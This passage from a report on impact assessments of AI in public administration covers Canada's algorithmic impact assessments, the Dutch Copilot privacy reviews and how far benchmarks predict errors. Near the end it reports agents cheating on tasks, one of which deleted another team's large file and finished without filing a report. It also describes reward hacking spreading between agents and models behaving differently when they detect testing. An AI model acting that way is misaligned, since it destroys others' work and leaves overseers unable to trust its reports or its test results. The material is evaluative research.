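The department completed the form twice, once for the start of testing on synthetic data in April 2024 and again for the start of testing on production data that August, according to the catalogue entry, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2024). The second version, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, uses the shorter form, number 0.10.0, which has a maximum of 126 points.

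The raw risk score was 54. Questions about data contributed 31 of those points, questions about impact 15 and questions about the project 8. The department earned 38 of 46 mitigation points, or 83%, so it could subtract 15% from the raw score. This lowered the score to 46, which is 37% of the maximum and falls in Level II. The raw score was 43% of the maximum, also Level II.

The department answered that the algorithm would not be a trade secret and would not be difficult to interpret or explain, so the two questions in the algorithm part added no points. The worst answers would have added 6 points and raised the final score to 51, or 40%, which is still Level II. The safeguards for this project would therefore have been the same regardless of what, if anything, the department knew about the algorithm.

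The forecasts of impact are the weakest part of the assessment. The department expected "little to no impact" on people's economic interests, even though the assistant advises on their pay, and it explained this rating in terms of cost savings. It expected a moderate impact on health and well-being, but explained that rating in terms of sparing the agents dull tasks. Neither answer deals with an employee who gets the wrong salary because an agent accepted bad advice. The department also expected the effects of a decision to be brief because staff can amend a wrong transaction, but the backlog consisted of cases that had already waited more than a year.

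In the April version of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, Public Services and Procurement Canada answered "no" to whether it would use information within a closed system, which the form defines as one without connections to the internet or any other system. In August it answered "yes", and the mitigation score rose from 37 to 38. The change is hard to explain, because in both versions the department reported that the assistant would connect to other IT systems. The extra point had no effect, because 37 was already just above the threshold of 36.8. But the scoring does not detect contradictions like this one, so a department could cross the threshold because of one.

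The only measured result in the assessment is that agents spent an average of 22% less time on each case. The figure is the same in both versions, so the department had it before testing on production data began. The assessment gives no figure for how often the advice was wrong, and the form had no question about that. This omission would matter more as use grew. In its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, the department planned to use AI to build automation for 160,000 cases between April 2025 and June 2026. If agents used an assistant on all of those cases, accepting bad advice in 1% of them would mean 1,600 mistakes.

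### Which model is underneath?

Neither version of the assessment names a language model or a supplier. The department ticked "content generation" in the list of capabilities, but the form defines this as sorting content and serving it for specific contexts, which older software can also do. The assistant probably did use a language model, though the pilot's catalogue entry does not identify it. That entry, also titled *GC HR and Pay* (Public Services and Procurement Canada, 2024), describes "natural language conversations with document references" and lists "generative" as a keyword.

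If so, some of the answers on the form look doubtful. The department stated that it had collected the training data itself. That could be true of the pay documents, but it could hardly be true of the text used to train a large language model, unless the department trained one from scratch. The department also stated that the algorithm was not a trade secret. That would be accurate for an openly published model, but whoever completed the form may have been thinking only of the department's own procedures.

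The department had also tried mPersona, a third-party tool, to see whether it could speed up pay processing. Public Services and Procurement Canada (2024) stated in May of that year that its staff had tested the tool only on public documents and had stopped using it. The department began testing the assistant on production data three months later, so the statement does not show which model the assistant used.

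A peer review might address what the department does not know. At Level II, the department must consult at least one expert before production and publish the review or a summary of it. It published a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the *GBA Plus Analysis Report* (2026), but apparently no peer review. It may not have needed one at that stage, because it classed the project as in the design phase and the directive exempts test environments. But the tests involved real pay cases, so it made little difference to the employees concerned whether the department called this a test or production. According to CKOM, the assistant and 30 compensation advisers processed more than 4,300 backlog transactions during testing.

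Other federal teams have been more open. The Canadian Digital Service (2025) described a trial service that answers the public's questions from government websites, and named in one sentence both the model (GPT 4.1) and the cloud service that hosted it (Microsoft's Azure in Canada). If readers had known which model the pay assistant used, they could have looked up the model's known weaknesses, though they still would not have known how often the assistant was wrong.

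Canada's federal AI register, launched in November 2025, fills only part of the gap. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register. It has fields for a system's developer and vendor, but they found that it obscures the discretion and training of the staff who operate the systems, and how those staff manage uncertainty. They concluded that the register presents AI as a reliable tool and makes AI-supported decisions harder to contest. The study examined how departments describe their systems, so it does not establish how well staff manage uncertainty in practice.

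### What the revised form adds

The Secretariat revised the directive and the questionnaire after the pay assessment. It planned to publish the new directive in late spring 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on a government wiki. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, as *SCITUS* (2026) notes.

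The revised questionnaire would have exposed much of what the pay assessment left out. Departments must now state who developed the system, who configured it and whether it is an off-the-shelf product. They must also describe the model and explain why they chose it. The benefits office could name the software firm as the developer and identify the language model in the model description, if the firm had told the office which model it was using.

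Another new question, whether the model is "discriminative" or "generative", works less well. The examples of generative models are linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes, old statistical methods that are generative in the technical sense that they model how the data arise. A spam filter from the 1990s could therefore count as generative, so an official who ticks "generative" has not made clear whether the system contains a language model.

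The most useful additions concern performance. Before production, a department has to state whether it has assessed how the system performs for people of different ages, languages, ethnicities and so on, and explain why if it has not. If it has, it must state whether it found differences and whether it considers them justified. A separate question covers people with disabilities. If the benefits office had tested its assistant and found errors on 14% of second-language applications but 4% of the others, it would have an obvious place to report this.

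The assessment has no question about the system's overall error rate. A department can report that rate when it describes how the system will change its performance indicators, but only if accuracy is one of them. If the indicators measure speed, an answer like "22% less time per case" is complete.

The department's next assessment, in March 2026, covered the Compensation Virtual Assistant, which was about to go into production. Public Services and Procurement Canada's catalogue entry, *GC HR and Pay* (2026), describes it as a search tool that checks compensation advisers' questions against approved policies and generates summaries with links to the original documents, which advisers can follow to check an answer. Its job is narrower than the prototype's, which also included calculations and advice on individual cases.

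The description does not name a model or supplier, or give an error rate. The term "search tool" may also mislead readers about the risk. A conventional search engine can miss the right passage, but a program that writes summaries can also misstate a passage it has found. The department had to describe the model if it used the revised questionnaire, but the tool may still have qualified for the old form because it was developed before the deadline.

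The federal guidance on generative AI now covers working with AI agents as well as generating content responsibly and disclosing the use of AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*. This guidance may help staff who use a chatbot for tasks outside the directive. It is separate from the AIA, and the directive's own testing rules matter more for administrative decisions.

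### Testing, monitoring and access

Even when a system's score is low, a department must set up processes to test the data and the underlying model before the system goes into production. Under the April 2023 directive, departments at every level had to test for unintended biases and other factors that could make outcomes unfair. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the revision, added accuracy and infringements of human rights. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes testing for accuracy as a requirement at every level.

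The best defence of the lowest-score rule is that a department that reaches Level I by not knowing the answers still has to find out some of them. But the directive sets no pass mark for the tests, and at Level I no outside expert checks their quality. Departments must publish information on how effective and efficient a system is, but this could be the time saved rather than an error rate.

Under the draft, peer reviewers would also review the AIA and its supporting documents, not only the system, as in the 2023 text. A reviewer who read the two pay assessments side by side would probably have asked about the closed system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists several kinds of relevant experience, including testing datasets for bias, building automated decision systems and researching the social effects of policies. A Level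 II project needs only one reviewer, who may therefore know a lot about discrimination but little about language models, or the reverse.

After launch, departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule. Under the draft, they must also record complaints, unexpected impacts and every case in which a person overrides the system, and use these records to correct problems. The number of overrides can understate the number of errors. In the benefits office, the assistant makes 2,000 wrong suggestions a year and caseworkers accept 70% of them, so they override about 600. That is 1.5% of all applications, which could be mistaken for a low error rate when the actual rate is 5%. The office can interpret the override count only if it also checks a sample of the suggestions that caseworkers accepted.

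For proprietary software, the directive requires the government to keep the right to access and test a system, including all released versions of its components, and the right to bring in outside auditors. These rights apply when a specific audit, investigation or court case makes access necessary. They do not guarantee that a department can test a product before buying it, so a department that wants to do so in time for its first AIA has to negotiate this separately.

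The April 2023 directive also required suppliers to deliver every released version of their proprietary components to the department for safekeeping, and the draft keeps a similar duty to obtain them. This can work for software that runs on a department's own computers. But a firm like the benefits office's supplier, which pays to use another company's model over the internet, can hand over only its own code because it has never had a copy of the model.

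## Do these assessments lead deployers to find out how the model behaves?

A deployer can complete the EU's FRIA or Canada's AIA without finding out how the model behaves, because neither requires it to report an overall error rate. Evaluation measures that rate by running the system on test cases and counting what it gets right. But evaluators often leave out the people affected by a decision, the law and the procedures around it.

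| | FRIA | AIA | Evaluation practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance, if the system is high-risk | Federal departments, for systems that help to make administrative decisions | Nobody in general; developers, researchers, auditors and some deployers choose to |
| Timing | Before first use, then when the deployer considers something out of date | At the start of design and before production, then on a schedule the department sets | Any time |
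| Scored or narrative | Narrative | Scored, with written explanations | Measured results |
| Measured error rates | Not required | Testing required, but no question about the overall rate | The main output |
| Unknowns | No rule | Lowest-scoring option | Untested behaviour is missing from the results |
| Outside review | None required; a regulator receives the result | At least one expert at Level II and two at Levels III and IV | Depends on who runs the tests |
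| Publication | Not required by Article 27 | Yes, on a government portal | Often none |
| Consequence of a bad result | None set by Article 27 | More safeguards and more senior approval | None, unless a contract or policy sets one |
| Affected people, law and procedure | Central | Included | Often left out |

Suppose an evaluator found that the benefits office's assistant misses a disability exemption in 6% of test cases. That figure would not show how long a wrongly refused applicant waits for an appeal, or whether the written reasons for the refusal would help them win it. The FRIA covers complaints and remedies, but the office could complete it without learning that the assistant makes this error.

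Evaluations can also go unpublished. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, examined a Latin American government's system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that the auditors found the system in practice detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but it has never been published. The Canadian form does better, at least on publication.

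### The paperwork criticism

The organisation that writes an impact assessment is usually the one that wants to use the system. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) starts from the fact that an assessment relies on expertise and information that only a project's creators have. The creators therefore have some discretion over what goes into it, and the rules work only if the creators cooperate willingly. Selbst was writing about technology firms. The benefits office has the additional problem that it depends on the software firm for many of the facts in its assessment, and both want the purchase to go ahead.

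*Assembling Accountability*, which Moss, Watkins and colleagues wrote for the research institute Data & Society, draws on impact assessments in environmental, human rights and privacy policy. They think the approach is promising because it describes harms and offers a way to identify who must put them right, but they warn against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics. Their ten components of an impact assessment include who does the assessing, whether the public can see the result and how people obtain redress. Article 27 covers complaints, but it does not require an independent assessor or publication.

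The warning about technical metrics is fair when a developer publishes a good average score and nothing else. An office that has no figures at all should still be asked for error rates, because more narrative will not supply them.

Suppliers now also help with the paperwork. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a fill-in template for public bodies carrying out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Microsoft's own AI assistant. It broadly follows a sample from Ireland's data protection regulator, and Microsoft tells customers that they remain responsible for meeting the legal requirements. A small authority with one privacy officer will probably welcome the template, but it gives Microsoft a large say in how its customers describe the risks of its product.

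The best reply to the critics is that even a self-interested author has to consider questions it might otherwise have skipped, and leaves a record that others can use. Selbst lists documentation as one goal of these assessments because it can support accountability and inform later policy. In a small example from Canada, outsiders can see that the department gave contradictory answers about whether its pay-backlog assistant was a closed system only because it had to publish its assessments. A regulator could likewise ask the benefits office for its error count and compare it with the forecast of fewer than 25 errors in 500 suggestions. The reply is much weaker when the record contains no claim that anyone can check.

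### What a map of one hiring process revealed

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes how a Swedish research team worked with a municipality and an outside auditor to assess a recruitment tool the municipality was considering. The team drew the whole hiring process as a diagram in which each point was a piece of information, such as an application or a score, and each arrow was a step in which a person or a program turned one piece into another. For every step they recorded who was responsible and what could go wrong, then followed the arrows forward to see whom an error would reach.

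The tool interviews candidates by chat and records their answers. A separate scoring module translates each answer, rates it on its own and adds up the weighted ratings to rank the candidates. Sometimes outsourced human assessors do the scoring instead.

The provider's risk assessment focused on the accuracy and fairness of its models. Its statistical tests had detected no bias by gender or ethnicity in the most used set of scoring models. But its tests and risk management did not fully address the human assessors, who read the whole interview and so pick up cues about a candidate's background that the models do not receive. Recruiters also could not tell from the screen whether a model or a person had produced a score.

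The provider also had not fully dealt with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Although it stated that the tool only supports recruiters' decisions, recruiters could not edit the scores, so disagreeing with the ranking took much more work than accepting it. The benefits office could check its assistant for the same fault in an afternoon by timing how long a caseworker takes to accept a suggestion and how long to change one.

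Other facts came only from the municipality, whose recruiters, managers and other staff described in ten interviews how hiring worked in practice. For jobs with many applicants, recruiters rated each candidate's recorded video, then sorted candidates among several vacancies, a step the tool lacks. The hiring manager took part only at the beginning and the end.

The tool's effect therefore depended on where in the hiring process the municipality used it, even though the model and its error rate would be the same in each case. As a first filter, it would influence which applicants got through, but recruiters would discard its scores afterwards. If it ran alongside the video interviews, recruiters would have two ratings and no rule for reconciling them. If it replaced the videos, they would choose from a list that the tool alone had produced.

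This is one case, and Brännström and colleagues withheld many details for confidentiality. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm, which was paid for the assessment. They do not describe the tool as built on a general-purpose model. Its scoring models were each tuned to a particular type of question, which makes their behaviour easier to determine than a general-purpose model's. The assessment did change the municipality's hiring process, though. In interviews three months later, staff reported new formal checkpoints and documentation routines.

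### Assessing impacts instead of models

The recruitment case supports a broader argument that deployers should assess a system's effects on people and not the model by itself. A model can pass a fairness test and still be part of an unfair process, because people choose when to use its output, what else to look at and whether to question it. Brännström and colleagues use the term "framing trap", from earlier work by Selbst and others, for the mistake of inferring that a whole system is fair because one component is. Deployers can also assess a system's effects without access to the model, which makes the approach practical for them.

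Studying the whole process also lets an assessor compare the tool with what it replaces. The municipality's existing video interviews gave a lot of weight to how candidates looked and spoke, which could introduce bias even without AI. An assessor who tested only the model would have missed that, and might have rejected a tool that was better than the interviews.

But a diagram shows where bias could enter, not whether it does, as Brännström and colleagues acknowledge. They judged from the diagram that the scoring module was unlikely to discriminate, then cited the provider's statistical tests in support. Their impact analysis still needed the provider's measurements of the model.

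*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* similarly argues that an assessment before use has to rely on earlier uses of the system, measurements in a test environment or accounts of how the developers built it. An office that is among the first to use an assistant has few earlier uses to consult, and the accounts come from the firm that built it, so the office is left with test measurements.

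If caseworkers again accept 70% of wrong suggestions, an assistant that errs on 2% of applications will lead to 560 wrong decisions a year, and one that errs on 10% will lead to 2,800. The office could describe its appeals process perfectly and still not know how many wrong decisions to prepare for.

The argument also assumes a particular use to study, and a general-purpose product may not have one. The Dutch central government ran into this difficulty in 2024. Its supplier-management team, SLM, negotiates with large technology companies for government bodies. It began a fundamental rights assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts, summarises and answers questions inside programs such as Word and Outlook. The AI Act did not require this assessment, but the team wanted experience with FRAIA, a Dutch national method. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) reports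 that the team concluded the method was less suitable for a general-purpose system and "temporarily" stopped the work to look for additional methods and guidance.

### How SURF assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot

The team did complete a DPIA of Copilot. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, published its own at the same time. A DPIA is easier to complete for a product like this, because testers can record which data leave a computer regardless of what the user is writing. It also covers one kind of bad output, since EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate.

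Computable, a Dutch IT news outlet, reported that SURF and outside privacy experts tested the paid education version of Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. According to VO Council's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisico's* (2024), they considered only staff and adult students because Microsoft did not offer the licence to minors. Their first report, in December 2024, ran to 213 pages and listed four high risks and seven lower ones. SURF advised its members not to use Copilot.

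PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes the testing behind the 217-page update that followed in September 2025. The testers intercepted network traffic while using Copilot and found 208 types of telemetry event, the automatic messages that software sends to its maker about how people use it. They also asked Copilot questions whose answers they could check. When asked about international data transfers, it suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but cited the same source for all of them, which was one of ten articles stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Neither method required access to the model's weights.

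Microsoft had responded to the first report with a letter of commitments, which Belghmidi reproduces in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*, and set itself a deadline of 4 April 2025. The ratings changed as follows.

| High risk in December 2024 | Microsoft's response | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot generates wrong or incomplete personal data, and users do not notice | Announced changes to the interface and cited a management certificate | Medium |
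| Microsoft keeps data about use for so long that someone could re-identify the user | Limited retention to 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs | Medium |
| People who ask for the data about them get incomplete and incomprehensible answers | Explained why some fields were empty | Low |
| Microsoft does not make clear which data it collects about use | Expanded its documentation | Low |

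The retention limit was a real concession. Microsoft could previously keep such data for as long as a user remained a customer, plus 180 days. Informatiebeveiligingsdienst's *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), which summarises the government's DPIA for Dutch municipalities, points out that this could exceed ten years for a long-serving employee. SURF still considered 18 months excessive.

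There was much less progress on inaccurate output. The government had asked for specific data on accuracy. Informatiebeveiligingsdienst reports that Microsoft claimed the answers were becoming more reliable but did not share the results of its measurements. In the letter that Belghmidi reproduces, Microsoft offered "insights into the privacy principle within its Responsible AI practices" and promised to look into ways for customers to evaluate accuracy themselves.

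Microsoft then pointed to its new certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In *Microsoft Update*, de Ranitz, the company's public sector lead, presented the certificate as evidence of investment in accuracy and described inaccurate output as a "shared responsibility" with customers. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard explain that the standard certifies an organisation's governance and documentation, not the behaviour of any deployed system. A company could therefore hold the certificate whether its assistant was wrong about people 1% of the time or 20%.

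*Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), by Privacy Company, the consultancy that did the assessment, attributes the fall in the rating from high to medium to measures that Microsoft had "taken or announced". It does not mention a measured improvement in accuracy. The announced measures included interface changes that would add "friction" to encourage users to check answers. According to PPC Land, the details were confidential and Microsoft had not yet introduced the changes. The assessors had therefore based the rating partly on measures that Microsoft had only promised, much as Canadian departments can earn mitigation points for plans.

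Microsoft's "Workplace Harms" filter made the accuracy of Copilot's answers harder to judge. The filter is meant to stop Copilot from drawing conclusions about employees from their workplace messages, but filtering can also make an answer incomplete. Customers could not switch the filter off or adjust it, and Microsoft had published only four sentences about its purpose.

Much of the remaining work fell to the institutions. According to Privacy Company, this included writing policies on generative AI, blocking access to the Bing search engine and seriously monitoring the quality of work that people produce with Copilot. The nine low ratings applied only if institutions took the recommended measures. SURF also asked them to pass on every complaint about inaccurate personal data. Complaints are useful, but people complain only about errors they notice, and the caseworkers in the SNAP experiment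 could not tell good suggestions from bad.

Both medium risks remained after another review in May 2026. The public account of that review is a Microsoft post by Kimmijser, *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, so its upbeat tone deserves some caution. On accuracy, Kimmijser repeated that users should review the output and that organisations must make sure their staff understand the tool.

Seventeen months of scrutiny had therefore produced a good account of what Copilot sends to Microsoft and some telling examples of its mistakes, but nobody outside Microsoft appears to have obtained the accuracy figures for Copilot.

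### Could a small deployer have done this alone?

A small deployer could have reproduced some of the tests. Anyone with a licence can put ten articles in a folder, ask about them and check the references. Intercepting and decoding 208 types of telemetry takes specialists, but a city could hire them for a few weeks.

A single benefits office could hardly have obtained the concessions from Microsoft. Microsoft's chief technology officer for the product signed the letter because SLM advises the whole Dutch government on what to buy, and Microsoft wrote there that it wanted SLM to "advise positively". A benefits office has nothing comparable to offer or withhold. It does gain from what others negotiate, since Microsoft presented the changes as benefiting all its commercial customers.

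The stated approach of New Zealand's Public Service Commission in its *M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) was to review Microsoft's documentation, consider official guidance and analyse whether Copilot changed the risks already identified for Microsoft 365. It did not include testing Copilot's answers.

The Commission rated over-reliance on AI output as a high risk without controls and a moderate one with them. The controls were a policy that staff must accept, mandatory training and a duty to check the output. The Commission judged that these would reduce the likelihood of over-reliance from "likely" to "unlikely". The SNAP experiment gives reason to doubt such a large reduction. An agency could test whether the controls work this well by planting some wrong answers and counting how many its staff catch.

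The Public Service Commission did better on matters it could inspect for itself. It holds information about survivors of abuse in care, so a mistake in file permissions could be serious. An adviser reviewed all its SharePoint sites, which SURF could not have done for it, and the Commission blocked Copilot from a small number of high-risk sites and from documents marked as restricted.

Some governments have put in far more effort centrally. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It, 2026), a DPIA of Copilot by two Danish state agencies, runs to 245 pages and reached its second version within three months. Few city offices could write one that long, or would need to if they could rely on someone else's. In the Netherlands, for example, Informatiebeveiligingsdienst sent municipalities the main findings in a few pages. It also advised them never to use Copilot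 on special categories of personal data, such as medical information, which a benefits office could have acted on the same day.

The invented office has bought a less famous product, so it may find no such assessment to reuse. In May 2026 Kimmijser described Copilot as the only AI product in the Netherlands that had been through a full DPIA. But the office's software firm probably has far fewer customers than Microsoft, so a contract covering 40,000 applications a year might give the office some influence over retention, logs and access for testing, though none over the company behind the language model. Several cities with the same assistant could negotiate together and share the cost of a technical investigation.

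They could not share everything. In 2025 SURF advised its members to weigh the risks separately for each type of use. A university that lets staff summarise meeting notes with Copilot learns little by doing so about using it to assess job applicants.

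## How much do a provider's published test results say about one deployment?

Accuracy figures for products like Copilot are hard to get, but providers of the general-purpose models inside them publish test scores with each release, and independent organisations publish their own. If the benefits office knows which model its assistant uses, it can look up these scores in minutes. It cannot work out its own error rate from them, but it can use them to rule out a poor model and decide what to test.

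A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Testers run a model on every task with instructions and settings they choose, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model passes. The score therefore depends on the tasks, the marking rule and the settings as well as on the model.

The marking rule can greatly affect a score. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the company Surge AI, is closer to benefits work than most, because the model has to combine facts from the text, tables, footnotes and exclusions of 100 professional documents. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, reported in September that the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2%. A task counts only if the answer meets every criterion that experts wrote for it, and there are 1,275 criteria, about 13 per document. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others,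 would pass only 34% of the tasks (0.92¹³). The 34% is the more relevant figure for the office if one missed exclusion is enough to refuse somebody wrongly, as it often is in benefits work.

### From a test score to a workplace

A benchmark score may not apply to the benefits office, because the test may not measure the skill the job needs, its items may not resemble the office's cases, or the model may run under different conditions from those in the test.

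**The skill.** A benchmark may not test the skill its name suggests. Civil Service Examination sounds relevant to office work, but its designers present it as a test of logical reasoning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) found that its questions also demand considerable competence in several other abilities, so a low score could mean poor logic or a different weakness. A test can also measure only part of the skill a deployer needs. Caseworkers with 160 applications to get through in a day need summaries that are short as well as correct. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked the model GPT-OSS 120B second of 39 for the factual correctness of its summaries, but 29th on a measure that penalises padding.

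In the same benchmark, the small model Qwen3 4B ranked first at answering questions about passages of a few hundred words. On questions about legal texts averaging 5,500 words, it ranked 20th, and its score for factual correctness fell from 0.557 to 0.291. Some of the fall may be due to errors in the reference answers for the legal texts, which nobody had checked by hand. A buyer who saw only the first result would have a poor idea of how well the model handles a long policy manual.

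Test conditions can differ from those in the deployment. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) passing tests by finding information they would not have in the real setting. One of its examples comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. A test of question answering also often gives the model the right passage, whereas in the benefits office the software firm's search has to find it. A model that answers perfectly from the right page will still be wrong if the search returns last year's page.

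### Thirty-nine models on German public-sector tasks

Dalerci and colleagues work at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company. In their experience, German public bodies often choose a model because of its media coverage or country of origin. The team tested 39 models in German on summarising documents, answering questions from a given text and extracting topics. The documents included EU legislation, Swiss court decisions and publications by German ministries.

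In August 2026 the team published *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, which covers energy use, provider transparency and knowledge of German politics for the same models. In the political test, models had to identify how 64 parties had answered questions before federal elections. The two best models, DeepSeek R1 from China and GPT-4o Mini from the US, were right 67.1% of the time, while always answering "agree" would have scored 47.5%. European models had no advantage, so buying one does not guarantee good knowledge of local politics.

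The earlier *MÖVE* paper also shows how much the choice of test data changes the rankings for summarising and question answering. Dalerci and colleagues ranked the models on public German-language datasets alone, then again after adding private datasets they had built to reflect German public administration.

| Effect of adding the private datasets | Summarising | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
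| Average change in a model's rank | 3.5 places | 4.2 places |
| Models that moved at least five places | 12 of 39 | 16 of 39 |
| Models in the top ten both times | 7 | 6 |

Both rankings use German-language data, and the second includes everything in the first, so the difference from an English-language leaderboard could well be greater.

On the other hand, ranks exaggerate small differences. In question answering, 16 models were statistically tied for first place. One of the private datasets also had only 40 summaries. The two rankings still agreed closely overall, with correlations of 0.91 for summarising and 0.88 for question answering. Dalerci and colleagues conclude that the public datasets are already a reliable basis for comparing models. A buyer could therefore use public results to rule out the weakest models, but a model's ranking third rather than eighth is not a good reason to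 pay more for it.

Averages can still mislead a buyer with an unusual workload. Mistral Small 3.1 came fourth overall in summarising, but it was first on two of the four datasets and 27th on the Swiss court decisions. Many of the models are now old, so their positions matter less than how much one model's position varied between kinds of document.

The scores also depend on the marker, which for several measures was another language model. When the team had three models mark the same samples, only one of five measures reached the usual threshold for acceptable agreement. On whether answers stuck to the source text, one model gave an average score of 0.82 and another 0.90. The stricter one rejected answers unless the text stated the link, while another accepted reasonable inferences. An office would probably want the stricter marker for benefit rules, but it can't tell from a single published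 score which kind the testers used.

### Wording and language

Dalerci and colleagues also gave 15 of the models three versions of the instruction to summarise, from a bare request to a detailed description of the sections they wanted, and used 850 summaries of EU legal documents. More specific instructions produced better summaries on average. The typical model's score varied by 3.4 points between the versions, while the best and worst models were 24 points apart. The choice of model therefore mattered about seven times as much as the wording, although changing the wording moved some mid-ranked models by up to seven places.

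That is fairly reassuring for a buyer comparing models, but less so for one who wants to forecast errors, because a change of 3.4 points in the benefits office's error rate would mean 1,360 more or fewer wrong suggestions a year. The experiment also covered only one task and used instructions that researchers had written carefully, whereas the instructions typed by caseworkers in a hurry will be less careful and more varied.

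Some of the smallest models made the cruder mistake of answering in the wrong language. On a German summarisation task, only 40% of the summaries from Smollm 1.7B were in German. The figure for EuroLLM 1.7B was 46%, although its developers designed it for European languages. Four other models reached at least 99%. A large current model is unlikely to answer in the wrong language, but it could misread a payslip in Turkish and still write a fluent suggestion. A good score in English or German would not rule that out for the office's 4,000 second-language applicants.

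### What guessing and cheating rates measure

Two published rates might seem to answer the office's question. The first comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis. The firm calls it a "hallucination rate", but it measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. It is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

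Leading models differ widely on this measure. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets it work longest on an answer. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Newer models do not always do better. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

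To find the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, a buyer has to multiply its guessing rate by the share of questions it failed to answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 50% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest. The first gives wrong answers to 5.9% of all questions and the second to 5.5%, even though the first model's guessing rate is about five times as high. The second model also leaves 44.5% of questions unanswered.

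Even the 5.9% would not measure how often the assistant gives wrong answers at the benefits office, because AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows, while the assistant is supposed to work from the applicant's papers and the policy manual. The guessing rate is still useful to a buyer, because sometimes the manual will have no rule for a case or the search will miss the rule. If the assistant runs on a model that guesses a lot, the office should check whether the assistant reports when it has found nothing.

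In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a cheating rate for 20 models. The rate is the share of runs (complete attempts by an agent at an ordinary task) in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

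An average over scenarios can hide large differences between them. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% rate could mean that it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. A buyer would want to know which and, in the second case, whether either of those two scenarios resembled its own work.

The 0.8% cheating rate does not measure how often the assistant makes wrong suggestions, because misreading a payslip is not cheating. In the benefits office, the closest equivalent to cheating would be recording a check of the income database that the assistant never made. The cheating rate would matter more if the software firm later let the assistant update files by itself.

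GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test and the highest guessing rate of the four models above. A buyer who looked at only one of these figures could think the model unusually trustworthy or unusually careless, depending on which one.

Cheating rates from different testers can't be compared without knowing how each tester defines cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. It relies on an automated monitor that can miss cases, so it presents its rates as lower bounds.

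How often an agent cheats also depends on what it sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for a product in which several agents share their work. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good conduct on a benchmark may not carry over to real applications.

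### Why a model cannot be certified as fair in general

Some providers publish fairness tests too, such as tests of whether a model's answers change with the name or ethnicity in a question. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can determine whether a general-purpose model is fair without knowing its use. Researchers disagree about what fairness is, but broadly agree that the groups to compare, the relevant facts about a person and the measure to use all depend on context. A general-purpose model is used in many contexts, so there is no single set of fair outcomes to test for.

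Speech recognition, for example, makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses it for transcripts, the mistakes enter the official record and can affect a judgment, whereas in a dictated shopping list they would be a nuisance.

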